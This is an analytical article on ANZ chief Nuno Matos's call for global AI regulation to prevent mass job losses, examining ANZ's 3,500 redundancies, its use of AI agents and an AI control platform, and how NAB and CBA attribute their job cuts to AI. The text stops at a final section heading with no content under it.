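# ANZ chief Nuno Matos's call for global AI rules to prevent a jobs crisis

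## What Matos told parliament, and the setting

On 12 November 2026 Nuno Matos, the chief executive of the Australian bank ANZ, told a parliamentary hearing in Canberra that if artificial intelligence (AI) led to layoffs of as much as 50%, the result would be a global crisis rather than an Australian one. He said AI was one of very few subjects that he thought needed global regulation, to keep societies out of trouble. ANZ is one of Australia's four largest banks and had shed 3,500 employees in the year to September. The committee's chair had just described big companies' use of AI, and its effect on jobs, as "really serious".

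*这是全球危机* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws partly on Bloomberg, reported the remarks in detail the same day. Its quotations are translations, so they convey what Matos meant but not his exact words. In translation, the sentence about 50% is conditional. Matos described what would follow if layoffs reached that level, and gave neither a probability nor a date. The site's editors left the condition out of their headline, which describes half of people losing their jobs, so a reader who saw only the headline would take the remark for a forecast.

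The figure is also looser than it looks. Layoffs of 50% could mean half the staff of a bank, half of all office workers or half of everyone in work. The period matters as much as the group. Losing half of all jobs over thirty years means losing a little over 2% a year, which many employers could manage by not replacing people who leave. Losing half over three years means losing about a fifth of the remaining jobs each year. ANZ's own cut gives a sense of scale: People Matters' *Australia’s ANZ to axe 3,500 jobs* put it at about 8% of the workforce, and a bank that repeated such a cut every year would halve its staff in a little over eight years. (ANZ denies that AI was behind the cut.)

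It is also unclear whether Matos chose the 50% figure himself or took it from a committee member's question. Figures of that size were already circulating. He had presumably given the number some thought if he volunteered it, but if he was accepting a hypothetical, he agreed only that such an outcome would be very bad. Until that is settled, the figure is best read as an illustration of a catastrophe, not as an ANZ estimate.

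Matos framed the remedy as a hope that the world's governments would be able to work together to keep the technology from creating social problems on a global scale. He advised workers to learn AI skills quickly, and 凤凰网 explained this with the familiar warning that a person may lose out to a colleague who uses AI better rather than to AI itself. That is sensible advice for one employee competing with another, but it has little bearing on the 50% case. If employers need half as many people, skill with AI may decide who stays without increasing the number of jobs.

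Matos also said that AI has a dark side, meaning that attackers could use it against banks, which the economy depends on at critical points. He had given this warning several times before. He considered adopting AI on a large scale without enough guardrails a big problem, and said no bank should build AI without also building the right controls. He said ANZ was developing its own control platform and using AI to fight fraud and find weaknesses in its networks.

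The reported warning combined several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Showing that AI is removing jobs now requires counting the lost jobs and establishing what caused the losses. The claim that AI could remove half of all jobs is a forecast. Even if that forecast is correct, national rules might be enough to prevent the harm without global ones.

### The bank and its chief executive

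Melbourne-based ANZ is the smallest of Australia's four largest banks, known as the "big four". The others are Commonwealth Bank (CBA), Westpac and National Australia Bank (NAB). ANZ had about 43,000 staff when it announced the 3,500 job cuts in September 2025, and around 40,000 a year later.

Matos, who is Portuguese, came from HSBC, where he ran the global personal banking and wealth business. He took over at ANZ in May 2025 from Shayne Elliott, who had led the bank for years. Kellie Ell noted in *Nuno Matos takes the helm at ANZ* that he started earlier than planned, having first agreed to begin on 3 July.

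ANZ was in trouble with its regulators when Matos took over. In April 2025 it had entered a court-enforceable undertaking with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks, over its handling of non-financial risk. Such risk covers losses and harms from conduct, systems and weak controls rather than from bad loans. A report by the consultancy McKinsey, which ANZ published in November 2025 as part of its work to fix these problems, described a "good news culture" that discouraged staff from speaking up about mistakes. Scott Murdoch, who covered that month's parliamentary hearing, quoted Matos as saying that it would be naive to claim the culture had changed after six months. ANZ's recent failures of control help to explain why, a year later, Matos put such weight on building controls at the same time as AI.

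Matos's call for global rules also stands out because he usually favours less regulation. At a Morgan Stanley conference in June 2026, he argued that Australia's regulatory regime had held back the country's growth. David Ross (2026) reported in *Regulations Stifling Growth, Says ANZ Boss* that Matos thought Australia had become risk-averse after the 2008 global financial crisis and needed a more entrepreneurial approach. The two positions are compatible, since his November remark made AI one of very few exceptions. Asking for new rules is a bigger concession from someone who usually wants fewer than from someone who often calls for regulation. However, governments are unlikely to agree on global rules soon, and asking for them costs a bank nothing this year.

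### The committee and its chair

The hearing was one of a series in which the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Economics (the "economics committee") publicly questions the chief executives of the big four banks each year. According to the House of Representatives' *Economics Committee releases report on the four major banks* (2025), the practice goes back to the 45th Parliament, elected in 2016. The committee can make recommendations, but it cannot make law.

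The committee's remit is wide. For the November 2025 hearings, the Parliament of Australia listed emerging technologies, scams, regional banking services, climate policy and the outstanding recommendations of a royal commission into misconduct by banks. The inquiry took no written submissions. Two banks appeared each day, and members could ask about almost anything. Tom Richardson reported in *The Nightly* that Matos discussed whether Australia could reach net zero emissions by 2050 and defended the decision of current and former ANZ leaders, including himself, to give up $33.4 million in bonuses (all sums here are in Australian dollars). According to the House Standing Committee on Economics, the first report of its current review also covers the banks' uptake of new technology as one of several subjects.

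Chief executives at these hearings talk for hours on subjects well outside banking. Matos's November 2026 remark on global AI regulation was an opinion he gave aloud, not a proposal that ANZ had drafted and costed.

ANZ and Westpac appeared at the 2026 hearings on Thursday 12 November, and NAB and CBA the next day. Jobs were bound to take up much of the time. On Monday 9 November, ANZ had reported a statutory net profit of $7.27 billion, up 23%, along with the 3,500 departures. According to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026), the big four had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs between them since September 2025. The Financial Services Union, which represents bank staff, estimated that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs had gone in two years, many of them offshored or replaced by AI. The union has an interest in a high count, and its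 estimate does not separate jobs lost to offshoring from those lost to AI.

The argument at the hearings depended on two terms, redundancy and offshoring. A redundancy is a dismissal because the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, not because of poor work. Offshoring is moving work to staff in another country. Offshoring and automation look the same to the person in Melbourne who is made redundant, but someone in India or Vietnam still does an offshored job. A bank can therefore cut thousands of Australian staff without AI doing any of their work.

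Ed Husic, the Labor member who chairs the committee, criticised both. The day before the hearings, he told ABC television that the banks were cutting Australian jobs and getting the work done offshore while announcing very healthy profits. A week earlier, he had called NAB's cuts in its technology, risk and compliance divisions "frankly disturbing". He also questioned whether directors' insurance would protect a board that brought in AI without thinking through the consequences, and said that such disputes had already begun in the United States.

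Husic, who chaired the hearings, had tried and failed to regulate AI in Australia as minister for industry and science. He had launched a consultation on "mandatory guardrails", minimum standards for high-risk AI across the economy, with an Australian AI Act as one way to impose them. The Nightly reported that he wanted such an act to replace what he called a "Swiss cheese landscape" of regulation. He lost his ministry in a factional deal after the May 2025 election, and ABC News (2026) reported that his proposal was gone by the end of that year.

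Husic was complaining about work moving overseas, which Australia's parliament could in principle act on alone, whereas Matos's 50% figure refers to work that would disappear everywhere at once.

### From the 2025 statement to the 2026 warning

A year earlier, Matos had opened his first appearance before the same committee with a prepared text, ANZ's *Opening Statement* (2025), which does not mention AI. He spent most of it apologising for the bank's regulatory failures and explaining how ANZ planned to fix them. Late in the statement, he attributed the job cuts to duplication. ANZ had bought Suncorp Bank and was also running an old and a new platform of its own, ANZ Classic and ANZ Plus, so it was in effect running three retail banks in Australia. Merging them to simplify the bank meant letting go of around 3,500 employees and 1,000 contractors.

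In 2025, Matos told the committee that the effect on branches, contact centres and customer support would be very limited. He said some kinds of job would grow, as ANZ aimed to have up to 50% more home lenders in its branches over five years, and close to 50% more bankers serving small businesses. He also acknowledged that ANZ and the union saw what was happening at the bank differently.

Matos had turned to a different subject by 15 September 2026, when he spoke at the Australian Financial Review Asia Summit in Sydney. A few days earlier, three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had warned about the pace of AI development and raised the idea of slowing it. According to Business Standard's *ANZ CEO Nuno Matos warns of AI risks, job cuts* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the event, Matos argued that the people building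 AI were themselves saying the risk was well above what they had expected, and that this "should tell us something very clear".

This argument from authority is fair up to a point. Amodei and Altman know their systems better than a banker can, and a company that calls for slower development is speaking against its short-term commercial interest. But the three had warned about how fast AI companies develop their models. Their expertise does not necessarily make them good judges of what banks and other employers will do with those models, and Matos did not claim that it does.

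Matos accepted that AI would find cures for diseases and extend what people can do, but he expected dangerous outcomes without "enough guardrails and limitations", such as attacks on physical and financial systems. "It'll attack infrastructure," he said. He also warned that mass job losses could destabilise society. He would not rule out sweeping cuts at ANZ because of AI, saying that "nobody knows" and that anyone who claimed to be certain was lying.

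By November, two months later, Matos was more specific on some points. He put a figure on the danger to society, 50%, though only as a hypothesis. He also said governments should agree on the guardrails together, having not said in September who should write them. At least in the reports, he now based his case for global rules on the layoffs themselves, whereas in September his concern had rested on what AI's makers were saying about their own products.

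Matos did not change his position on ANZ's own staff. The Queenslander's *Big bank ‘deeply sorry’ for underpaying workers $127m* (2026), which covers both days of the hearings, reports that he could not guarantee his workforce would be unaffected by AI, and that ANZ denied any link between AI and the 3,500 departures. Andrew Irvine, the chief executive of NAB, could not give that guarantee for his bank either. ANZ's denial is consistent with Matos's refusal to promise anything about future cuts, since it concerned only the last round. But it means his warning rested on what AI might do later, and he was not presenting ANZ as an example.

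### What the call left open

Matos asked for global regulation without saying what it should regulate. The harms he listed would need quite different rules. To stop AI from being used as a weapon against banks and power grids, governments would have to regulate the companies that build the most capable models, or control who gets access to those models. Employers decide on layoffs, so a rule aimed at layoffs would have to bind employers, including ANZ. It might limit how fast firms replace people, make them consult or retrain staff first, or tax them to support those who lose their jobs.

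His one concrete example of a safeguard concerns security. The iTnews article *ANZ stands up an 'enterprise AI control plane'* reports that the bank set up this system as a means of centralised governance and control. Such a system can govern what a bank's AI programs may do, but it does not limit how many people the bank employs, and Matos did not suggest that it would.

In his reported remarks, Matos also did not explain why the rules would have to be global. Even if a crisis hit every country, each could still protect its own workers under its own laws. The case for global rules rests on the further claim that a country acting alone would be worse off, because companies would move the work elsewhere or lose business to foreign rivals that had automated freely. Offshoring lends this claim some support. NAB already has one in five of its 43,000 workers in India and Vietnam, so an Australian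 rule that made local jobs more expensive to cut might also make employers slower to create them in Australia. Matos is not on record as having made this argument.

Matos spoke only of governments cooperating on the rules, and named no treaty, international body or group of countries that might begin. His own September example suggests how hard that cooperation would be. Musk, Amodei and Altman all run American companies, and when they floated a slower pace, President Donald Trump rebuked them. Husic gave a similar account of Australia's attempt to set its own rules, telling ABC News that the government had put AI regulation in the "too hard" basket and "blinked in the face of Donald Trump".

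## ANZ's own job cuts and its use of AI

ANZ announced its job cuts on 9 September 2025, four months after Matos became chief executive. ANZ (2025) expected the 3,500 employees to leave by September 2026 and put the restructuring charge at about $560 million before tax, or at most $160,000 per employee. The bank was ending or reviewing the agreements with outside firms under which the 1,000 contractors worked.

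The bank said it was removing duplication and stopping work that did not support its priorities. Richardson reported in *ANZ bank parliamentary enquiry* that Matos, answering to the economics committee in November 2025, said of the job cuts to Labor MP Julie-Ann Campbell, "It's not driven at all by AI, it's driven by eliminating duplication." Matos said the cuts fell largely on middle management.

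The kind of job cut fits this account fairly well. A bank that merges two retail departments no longer needs two heads of mortgage marketing, and no software has to take over the second one's work. If AI had been the main cause, the losses would more likely have begun in contact centres, document processing and coding, where language models were already useful in 2025. Still, "largely" means that other kinds of job may have gone too, and AI can do some of middle managers' work, such as compiling reports and passing on information.

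The timing fits Matos's explanation less well. When the last of the 3,500 people left, ANZ was still running many of the duplicated systems whose removal was supposed to make their jobs unnecessary. According to ANZ's *2026 Third Quarter Trading Update* (2026), the bank aimed to have completed 57% of the work of integrating Suncorp Bank by the end of September 2026, and 45% of the work on a single system for serving customers. This does not contradict Matos, because the bank could merge layers of management before it merged computer systems. But either many of the jobs had little to do with the duplicated systems, or the remaining staff took on more work, or something else made up for the lost staff.

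### The mistaken emails and the union

In late August 2025, about two weeks before the main announcement, some staff in ANZ's retail bank learned by accident that they were losing their jobs. Automated emails asked them to return their laptops and gave their leaving dates before their managers had told them. Bruce Rush, who was then running the retail division, apologised to staff, but ANZ did not withdraw the redundancies.

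The Finance Sector Union condemned how these people had found out, and it opposed the wider cuts. ANZ responded mainly by promising to keep consulting staff and unions and by offering those affected career advice, planning support and access to a retraining fund. Matos told the committee that he was not proud of the redundancies, but said that ANZ was too complex and had many projects that did not serve its aims.

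The episode involved an automated process, but sending an email too early is an ordinary administrative failure and doesn't show whether AI replaced anyone. The union's claim that Australian banks have been offshoring jobs or replacing them with AI is more relevant, because it contradicts ANZ's explanation. Neither side has settled the disagreement with figures. The union's estimate covers the whole industry and doesn't show what happened to particular jobs at ANZ, while ANZ is vouching for its own decision.

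### Departures, headcount and profit

ANZ met its job-cut target. The New Daily's *ANZ's cash profit soars to $7.6 billion* (2026) reported more than 3,500 redundancies when the bank announced its annual results on 9 November. The total includes departures from before the twelve months to September 2026, because ANZ started its count on 1 April 2025, five months before it announced the cuts and a month before Matos arrived. By the end of December 2025, more than 60% of the 3,500 roles had gone, according to Quartr's *ANZ Group (ANZ) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). By the end of June 2026, the share was 84%, or about 2,940 roles.

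ANZ counts these roles as full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half a week count as one role. The number of people who left may therefore be higher than the number of roles.

The count also covers only departures, so it can differ from the fall in headcount. People resign and retire every year, and the bank hires others. If ANZ made 3,500 people redundant, replaced everyone who left for other reasons, and hired 1,000 extra home lenders and business bankers, its staff would fall by 2,500. With the same 3,500 redundancies, its staff would fall by 4,500 if it hired no extra bankers and did not replace 1,000 of the people who resigned or retired.

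The available headcounts are too rough to show which of these is closer to what happened. They suggest a net fall of about 3,000, from about 43,000 staff to around 40,000, but if both figures are rounded to the nearest thousand, the true fall could be anywhere from 2,000 to 4,000. The starting figure is also uncertain. In November 2025 the Geraldton Guardian put it at around 42,000 employees and reported 4,500 redundancies, a total that includes the 1,000 contractors as well as the 3,500 employees. Contractors are not on the bank's payroll, so dividing 4,500 by the number of employees overstates the share of employees cut.

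This matters for the argument about AI because jobs can disappear without redundancies. If a team of ten starts using an AI tool and two people then leave for other employers, the manager may find that eight can do the work and not replace them. The union and the committee would not usually count this as a job loss, and ANZ's statement that AI did not drive the redundancies would still be true, but people outside the bank would have two fewer jobs to apply for.

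The 23% rise was in statutory profit, which is calculated under accounting rules. Cash profit, the bank's own measure of its core business, rose 31% to $7.59 billion. Both rises are measured against an unusually poor 2025. ANZ's *2025 Full Year Result & Proposed Final Dividend* (2025) lists $1,109 million of "significant items" that reduced that year's profit, including a settlement with the corporate regulator and the cost of the restructuring. Without those items, the 2025 cash profit would have been $6,896 million, and the 2026 rise would have been about 10%.

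The Shepparton News reported the redundancy charge in the 2025 accounts as $414 million rather than $560 million. The smaller figure is probably the after-tax cost, since the significant items add up exactly to the gap between two after-tax profits. In effect, ANZ booked most of the cost of the redundancies in one financial year and received much of the benefit in the next, so comparing the two years makes the cuts look more profitable than they were.

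Matos credited ANZ's profit to a year of "disciplined" cost savings and reported a productivity benefit of $902 million, more than the $875 million ANZ had forecast at the half year. Job cuts are unlikely to account for all of it, because that would mean saving about $258,000 for each of the 3,500 people, many of whom were still on the payroll for part of the year. ANZ said in August that lower spending on outside suppliers had also helped.

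When Matos commented on the half-year results in May and the quarterly results in August, he attributed the gains to simplifying the bank and did not mention AI. This is modest evidence for his denial. A chief executive has reasons to play down AI in front of a parliamentary committee worried about jobs, but investors tend to welcome news that AI is saving money.

### What ANZ does with AI

ANZ was an early and keen adopter of AI. In 2024, under Matos's predecessor, it planned to put 3,000 of its leaders through a training centre set up with Microsoft. They would get licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant and, according to iTnews' *ANZ to put 3000 leaders through an AI "immersion centre"*, were meant "to accelerate AI adoption" in their teams. Gerard Florian, then the bank's head of technology, said it was embracing generative AI in every line of business to serve and protect customers,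 process work and meet regulatory standards. Many bank employees who never meet a customer work on the last two tasks.

The bank has since moved from assistants, which respond to one request at a time, to agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with less supervision. It has bought Agentforce, a platform for building such agents, from the American software company Salesforce for its business bankers. Computer Weekly described the deal as a major win for Salesforce, which was under pressure to show that its AI tools earned customers a return, but the purchase shows only that ANZ expects a benefit.

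A large engineering project that ANZ finished in November 2026 provides better evidence. ANZ worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to move one of its biggest data platforms, which supports payments and business banking, from its own computers to Amazon's cloud. The move involved 300 million files and 4,500 automated workflows. AI agents helped to analyse the old code, convert it and test the results, and an AI assistant helped engineers find the causes of slow performance. Bacudo (2026) reported in *ANZ migrates major data platform to AWS in six months* that ANZ estimated the agents cut migration effort by 35% compared with more traditional methods. Testing and validation reduced defects and rework by about half. The project took six months instead of the expected eighteen.

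The 35% reduction in effort is a better guide to how much labour AI saved than the shorter timetable. With 35% less effort, a team of fixed size should finish an eighteen-month project in just under twelve months. To finish in six, ANZ and AWS must have used more people at once, found the job easier than planned, or started from too cautious an estimate. Both companies have an interest in a good result, since AWS sells the service and ANZ's technology managers chose it. Even so, saving about a third of the effort on a complicated job in a working bank is substantial, and a bank with many such projects would need fewer engineers unless it took on more projects.

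It is unclear whose labour the agents saved. AWS's consulting arm carried out the migration, so without the agents, some of the extra work would have been done by AWS staff or other outside firms, not ANZ employees. AI could therefore reduce the work ANZ buys in well before it affects the bank's headcount. Chris Casey, who runs AWS in Australia and New Zealand, said the tools gave teams more time for work that needed expertise and judgement. That may be true of those who stayed on the project, but ANZ has not said how many people it would have needed without the agents.

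The migration is part of ANZ's 2026 technology strategy. iTnews covered the strategy's release in *ANZ Banking Group has a new tech strategy*, six months after Donald Patra became chief information officer. Patra's *Building ANZ's technology future* (2026) lists nine strategic priorities that support ANZ 2030, the bank's wider plan. He wrote that technology divisions across the industry were facing the rapid rise of AI, more sophisticated cyber attacks and the hard work of unwinding old systems, all at once.

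Patra's plan makes it harder to tell whether AI or duplication caused a job cut. ANZ wants to retire old platforms, and AI makes that quicker. If a duplicate system closes a year early, the jobs of the people who maintain it may end a year early too. ANZ could correctly list those losses under simplification, even though AI had brought them forward. The data migration came too late to explain most of the 3,500 departures, and ANZ had set that number in September 2025, when AI agents were much less capable. But the bank does not expect to finish integrating Suncorp until June 2027, so it will have much better tools for its next round of simplification.

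### Cyber defence and the control platform

Security is the part of ANZ's AI work closest to what Matos says in public. In August 2026 ANZ hired Sandro Bucchianeri, previously NAB's head of security, to lead its information and cyber security (ANZ, 2026). The bank has also replaced sensitive values in almost 80 terabytes of data on its new data platform with codes known as tokens, which are of little use to a thief without access to the system that translates them back.

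Using AI to look for fraud or weak points in a network does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs. A program that finds more suspicious payments creates more cases for people to investigate, at least until another program can investigate them. If attackers also use AI, the bank may need all the extra capacity just to stay as safe as it was.

ANZ's other main safeguard is the "enterprise AI control plane" that iTnews reported. In computing, a control plane is the layer of a system that sets the rules for the layer that does the work. For AI agents, a control plane typically keeps a register of every agent in use, gives each one an identity and a set of permissions, checks its actions against the company's rules, and records them. An agent that prepares loan summaries might be allowed to read a customer's file but not to change it or move money. If the agent does something it shouldn't,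 staff can find it in the register and switch it off from one place.

This is a sensible precaution for a bank with ANZ's recent record, since a central register makes it harder for a department to run an agent that nobody else knows about. How well it works will depend on whether every agent really has to go through it and whether somebody reads the records.

The platform may also speed up the job losses that Matos fears. Banks keep people in routine roles partly because they cannot yet trust a program to do the work unsupervised. Better protection against accidents and attacks could therefore lead to more automation, because ANZ can safely give agents more of the work once it can limit what they do and prove this to a regulator.

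### Is the warning at odds with the conduct?

Matos warned parliament about mass layoffs three days after announcing a large rise in profit, at the end of a programme that had cut more than 3,500 jobs. A union member would understandably find this hard to accept, because Matos was asking governments to prevent job losses that looked much like those his own bank had just made, only on a much larger scale.

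Matos's job cuts at ANZ are consistent with his warning about AI because the two can have different causes. A chief executive can merge three retail banks because running three is wasteful, and also believe that AI may later remove far more jobs. The evidence from ANZ mostly supports this explanation for the 2025 decision. The bank set the target early, had an unusual amount of duplication and directed the cuts mainly at managers.

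But the reply covers only the reasons for the cuts. Losing a job has much the same effect on the worker, and on the shops where the worker spent that salary, whether the cause was a merger or AI. If Matos thinks mass unemployment is dangerous to society, then ordinary restructuring adds a little to the danger, and he could have explained why ANZ's share was acceptable. He defended the cuts by saying the bank had to become simpler to perform well, and other employers will be able to say the same when they adopt AI.

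ANZ could also act without waiting for governments. It could promise a minimum period of notice before an AI system takes over a group's work, offer retraining before it advertises outside, or publish the number of posts it closes because of AI. Matos has declined to guarantee that AI will not lead to job losses at ANZ, which is honest, but he could make smaller promises without knowing the future. A bank that acted alone would bear costs its rivals avoided. That is a fair reason to want common rules on the expensive measures, but a poor reason not to publish how many posts it closes because of AI.

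On balance, the cuts ANZ has already made do not support the charge of hypocrisy, as long as Matos's account of them is accurate. The charge would be much stronger if ANZ were quietly using AI to shrink its staff by not replacing people who leave.

### How to tell whether AI let ANZ leave posts unfilled

A recent case shows why a count of redundancies would not be enough. In September 2026, ANZ's New Zealand arm told technology staff that it wanted to cut more than 100 of its 1,500 permanent IT jobs. News Wire's *ANZ proposes cutting 100+ New Zealand IT jobs* (2026), which drew on reports in the Australian Financial Review and the New Zealand press, said the bank might give its software testing to a single outside company, possibly overseas. AI agents now do a good deal of software testing, as they did in ANZ's own data migration. If the supplier wins the contract because it tests with agents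 and a few engineers, AI will have replaced most of the New Zealand testers, but ANZ's records will show only a change of supplier.

An investigator would therefore want to know who or what now does the work of each post that ANZ closed or left empty. A colleague, a supplier, an employee in another country or a program may do it, or the bank may have stopped doing it. Only the last possibility clearly fits ANZ's account of stopped projects. If a colleague has taken on the work, the investigator would also need to know whether that person is working longer hours or using an AI tool that saves time.

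Vacancy data would give a more direct test. ANZ's teams presumably received AI tools at different times, so an investigator could compare how often each team replaced departing staff before and after it got the tools. Suppose teams without the tools kept filling 85 of every 100 vacancies, while teams with them dropped from 85 to 60. A general hiring freeze could not explain that gap, because it would have affected both groups. However, managers might have given the tools first to teams they already planned to shrink. Data on when and why ANZ chose each team would help rule that out.

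ANZ's lending grew by 3% in the three months to June 2026 while its staff shrank, but this is weak evidence of automation because the value of loans is a poor measure of work. A $2 million mortgage does not take four times as long to process as a $500,000 one. The numbers of applications, calls and fraud cases handled per employee would be much better measures. If those rose sharply, with no increase in overtime, supplier spending or overseas staff, AI would be a likely explanation, though simpler products and systems could have the same effect.

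Outsiders can collect some of this. ANZ's job advertisements are public, and a steady fall in openings for junior analysts or testers would appear there before it appeared in any redundancy figure. The union could ask its members which tasks their teams have handed to AI, although people who fear for their jobs may overstate how much. The most useful documents are inside the bank. Before a company buys an AI system, it usually prepares a business case that estimates the savings, often in full-time equivalents, and the economics committee could ask Matos for those estimates. It could start with the data migration, for which ANZ has already estimated the effort saved. The committee could ask how many employees and contractors worked on it and what they did next.

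## How the other three big banks explain their job cuts

ANZ denies that AI drove any of its 3,500 redundancies, but NAB attributes 15 of the 2,500 jobs it plans to cut in Australia to AI. CBA announced in 2025 that an AI system had made 45 call-centre jobs unnecessary, then admitted that this was wrong. Westpac has estimated how much staff time AI saves rather than how many jobs it replaces.

All these answers depend on deciding how much of a job cut AI caused and how much came from restructuring, offshoring or weak demand. One test is whether the job would still exist if the bank had no AI, and another is whether an AI system now does that person's work. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose ten compliance officers each save a fifth of their time by drafting reports with AI, and the bank then reorganises the team and makes two of them redundant. The bank could truthfully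 report that AI replaced nobody, because the other eight officers took on the work, even though the team would still have ten members without AI.

### NAB's 2,500 cuts and the figure of 15

NAB announced its job cuts on Tuesday 20 October 2026, emailing staff as it notified the stock exchange. The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026) quotes the email from chief executive Andrew Irvine. He wrote that NAB expected to cut up to 2,500 roles in its 2027 financial year, including up to 1,500 before the end of 2026. It would also use fewer consultants and contractors. Some reports gave the deadline as mid-2027, but NAB's financial year ends in September.

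NAB later postponed the first departures until late January. Some staff still found out early that they were losing their jobs, because NAB emailed them about the removal of their computer access, as iTnews reported in *NAB alerts staff to redundancies with IT access revocation emails*. NAB apologised, as ANZ had after a similar mistake in 2025.

NAB attributed the cuts to harder economic conditions, rising customer expectations, competition and "rapid technological change", according to Tchetchenian (2026) in *NAB swings the axe with bank to cut 6% of workforce*. The bank expected the restructure to cost about $300 million before tax, compared with about $80 million in each of the two previous years. Because NAB was already spending money on restructuring every year, some of the cuts would probably have happened anyway, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI.

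NAB's weak results are also a plausible cause of its job cuts, since they give the bank a reason to cut costs regardless of what AI can do. Its net profit fell by about 9%, from $6.76 billion in 2025 to $6.14 billion in 2026, while ANZ's rose. Irvine told the economics committee that the economy was weaker and that business lending was tying up more of the bank's capital.

According to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026), the Finance Sector Union said that NAB executives "refused to confirm" whether AI had played a part at a meeting on the day of the announcement. The figure of 15, or 0.6% of the planned cuts, emerged later in coverage of the hearing on 13 November. The Queenslander reported it without explaining how NAB had counted.

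On 9 October, eleven days before the announcement, Pete Steel, NAB's head of technology and AI, told the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the "Joint AI committee", which is separate from the economics committee) that NAB had not lost roles to AI. He then corrected himself, saying "we haven't lost FTE [full-time equivalent] employees to AI". The correction suggests that some roles had gone but the people in them had stayed. Steel said NAB had moved people into customer-facing work and created some new jobs managing AI. He expected such moves to "only go so far" before workforces began to change in size.

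Moving staff to other roles is much better for them than dismissing them, but it can still leave people outside the bank with fewer jobs to apply for, as leaving a vacancy unfilled does.

NAB's figure of 15 is plausible if it counts only jobs that an AI system has taken over completely. Irvine told the committee that the cuts were top-heavy and would remove 15% of the executive leadership group, and AI does not yet do senior managers' jobs. But 15 looks much too low if it is meant to include every job that NAB would have kept without AI. The cuts that Husic criticised were in divisions where people write code, review documents and draft reports, and language models were good at all of these tasks by late 2026. NAB also listed technological change among its reasons for the whole restructure, which would be odd if technology explained only 15 of the 2,500 cuts. However, technological change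 includes more than AI. Customers' move to banking apps, for example, also changes the staff a bank needs.

### The jobs NAB moved overseas

On the available figures, offshoring accounts for more of NAB's cuts than AI does, though still only a small part. The union said NAB had told it that about 180 roles would move to the bank's offices in India and Vietnam. If these do not overlap with the 15 AI-related redundancies, the two groups add up to about 195 roles, just under 8% of the total. NAB attributes the rest to simplifying the bank.

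Smaller rounds of job cuts at NAB had a much clearer link to offshoring. Murdoch (2025) reported that in September 2025 the bank cut 410 technology and operations jobs in Australia while creating 127 in India and Vietnam. RTTNews' *National Australia Bank to reportedly cut around 170 jobs* describes another proposal, which would have made 447 roles redundant, created 277 in Australia and added 237 overseas. NAB would have had 170 fewer jobs in Australia but 67 more in total. If AI had taken over most of the work in those 447 roles, the bank would have had little reason to add 514 others, unless the new roles involved different work.

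About a fifth of NAB's 43,000 staff now work in India and Vietnam. Irvine told the committee that this was partly because Australia did not train enough suitable people. He said the bank hired about 180 university graduates a year in Australia and wanted to hire more, but couldn't find people with the right skills for every position. A skills shortage may explain some of the offshoring, but it is a weaker explanation for moving the 180 roles in the October plan, since Australians with the right skills were presumably already doing those jobs. Lower wages are a more obvious reason, and the union has accused NAB of moving skilled work to cheaper countries.

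The split between local and overseas staff may also explain why press reports give different percentages for NAB's cut. The 2,500 jobs are about 6% of NAB's whole workforce, the share most outlets reported in October. The Queenslander reported 7% after the hearing. If all the jobs are in Australia, where NAB has about 34,400 people, they are just over 7% of its staff there.

Irvine has been more open about the future than about the October cuts. At a NAB business summit in August 2026, he said some roles would go, some would change and new ones would appear, as in earlier industrial revolutions. He gave the example of NAB itself, which once employed thousands of tellers and clerks and ran large typing pools, yet has more staff today. In November he told the committee that AI would "ultimately have implications for the future workforce in banking or any other industry".

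The typing pools are a fair reminder that a bank can lose whole occupations without shrinking. But NAB's larger workforce now includes the 8,600 people in India and Vietnam, so the comparison does not show that all the lost jobs were replaced in Australia. The earlier changes also took decades, which gave many typists time to retire or retrain, while workers displaced by AI might have less time.

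### The voice bot that did not replace 45 people at CBA

CBA gave the clearest example of a bank naming AI as the cause of job cuts, and it had to back down within weeks. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to answer calls. These jobs were half of a round of 90 cuts, according to *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025). The bank argued that the bot had reduced the number of calls reaching its staff.

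The union's members in the call centre disagreed. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, the Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August CBA backed down. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI driven job cuts admits error* quotes the bank as saying that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and that the roles were therefore not redundant. CBA apologised to the 45 people and let them choose whether to keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

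CBA's own figure did not obviously support cutting 45 jobs. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Forty-five people working 38 hours each provide 1,710 hours a week, so each avoided call would have to take about 51 minutes to free that much time. If a typical call took ten minutes, including writing notes afterwards, the bot would save about 333 hours a week, or the work of nine people. Breaks, training and quiet periods would raise that number a little, but not to 45. CBA may have expected the bot to take over many more calls later, or it may have had other reasons for the cuts.

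The union argued that CBA had used AI as "a cover for slashing secure jobs". But CBA's managers may have believed that the bot would do the work and cut the jobs too early. The bank's apology fits this explanation better, since it admitted to a careless assessment, although a bank would be unlikely to admit that it had used AI as an excuse. If the managers were sincere, AI did cause the redundancies, through their expectations of it. In a similar case noted by Information Age, the Swedish payments company Klarna replaced customer service staff with chatbots and later rehired some of the staff.

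Matos's warning applies differently to companies that use AI as an excuse for job cuts and companies that overestimate it. A company using AI as an excuse would probably have cut the jobs however good or bad the technology was. A company that cuts jobs because it expects too much of AI can do damage before the technology works. It may correct the mistake, as CBA did, but CBA had a union in the call centre to point out that calls were still coming in. In an office where work is harder to measure, managers might take much longer to notice, and the remaining staff might work longer hours.

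The case is small, since the 45 jobs were less than 2% of CBA's contact-centre staff of about 2,400. It also dates from 2025, and voice systems have improved considerably since then, so a bank that tried the same thing now might not have to hire people back.

### CBA's later cuts and Comyn's argument

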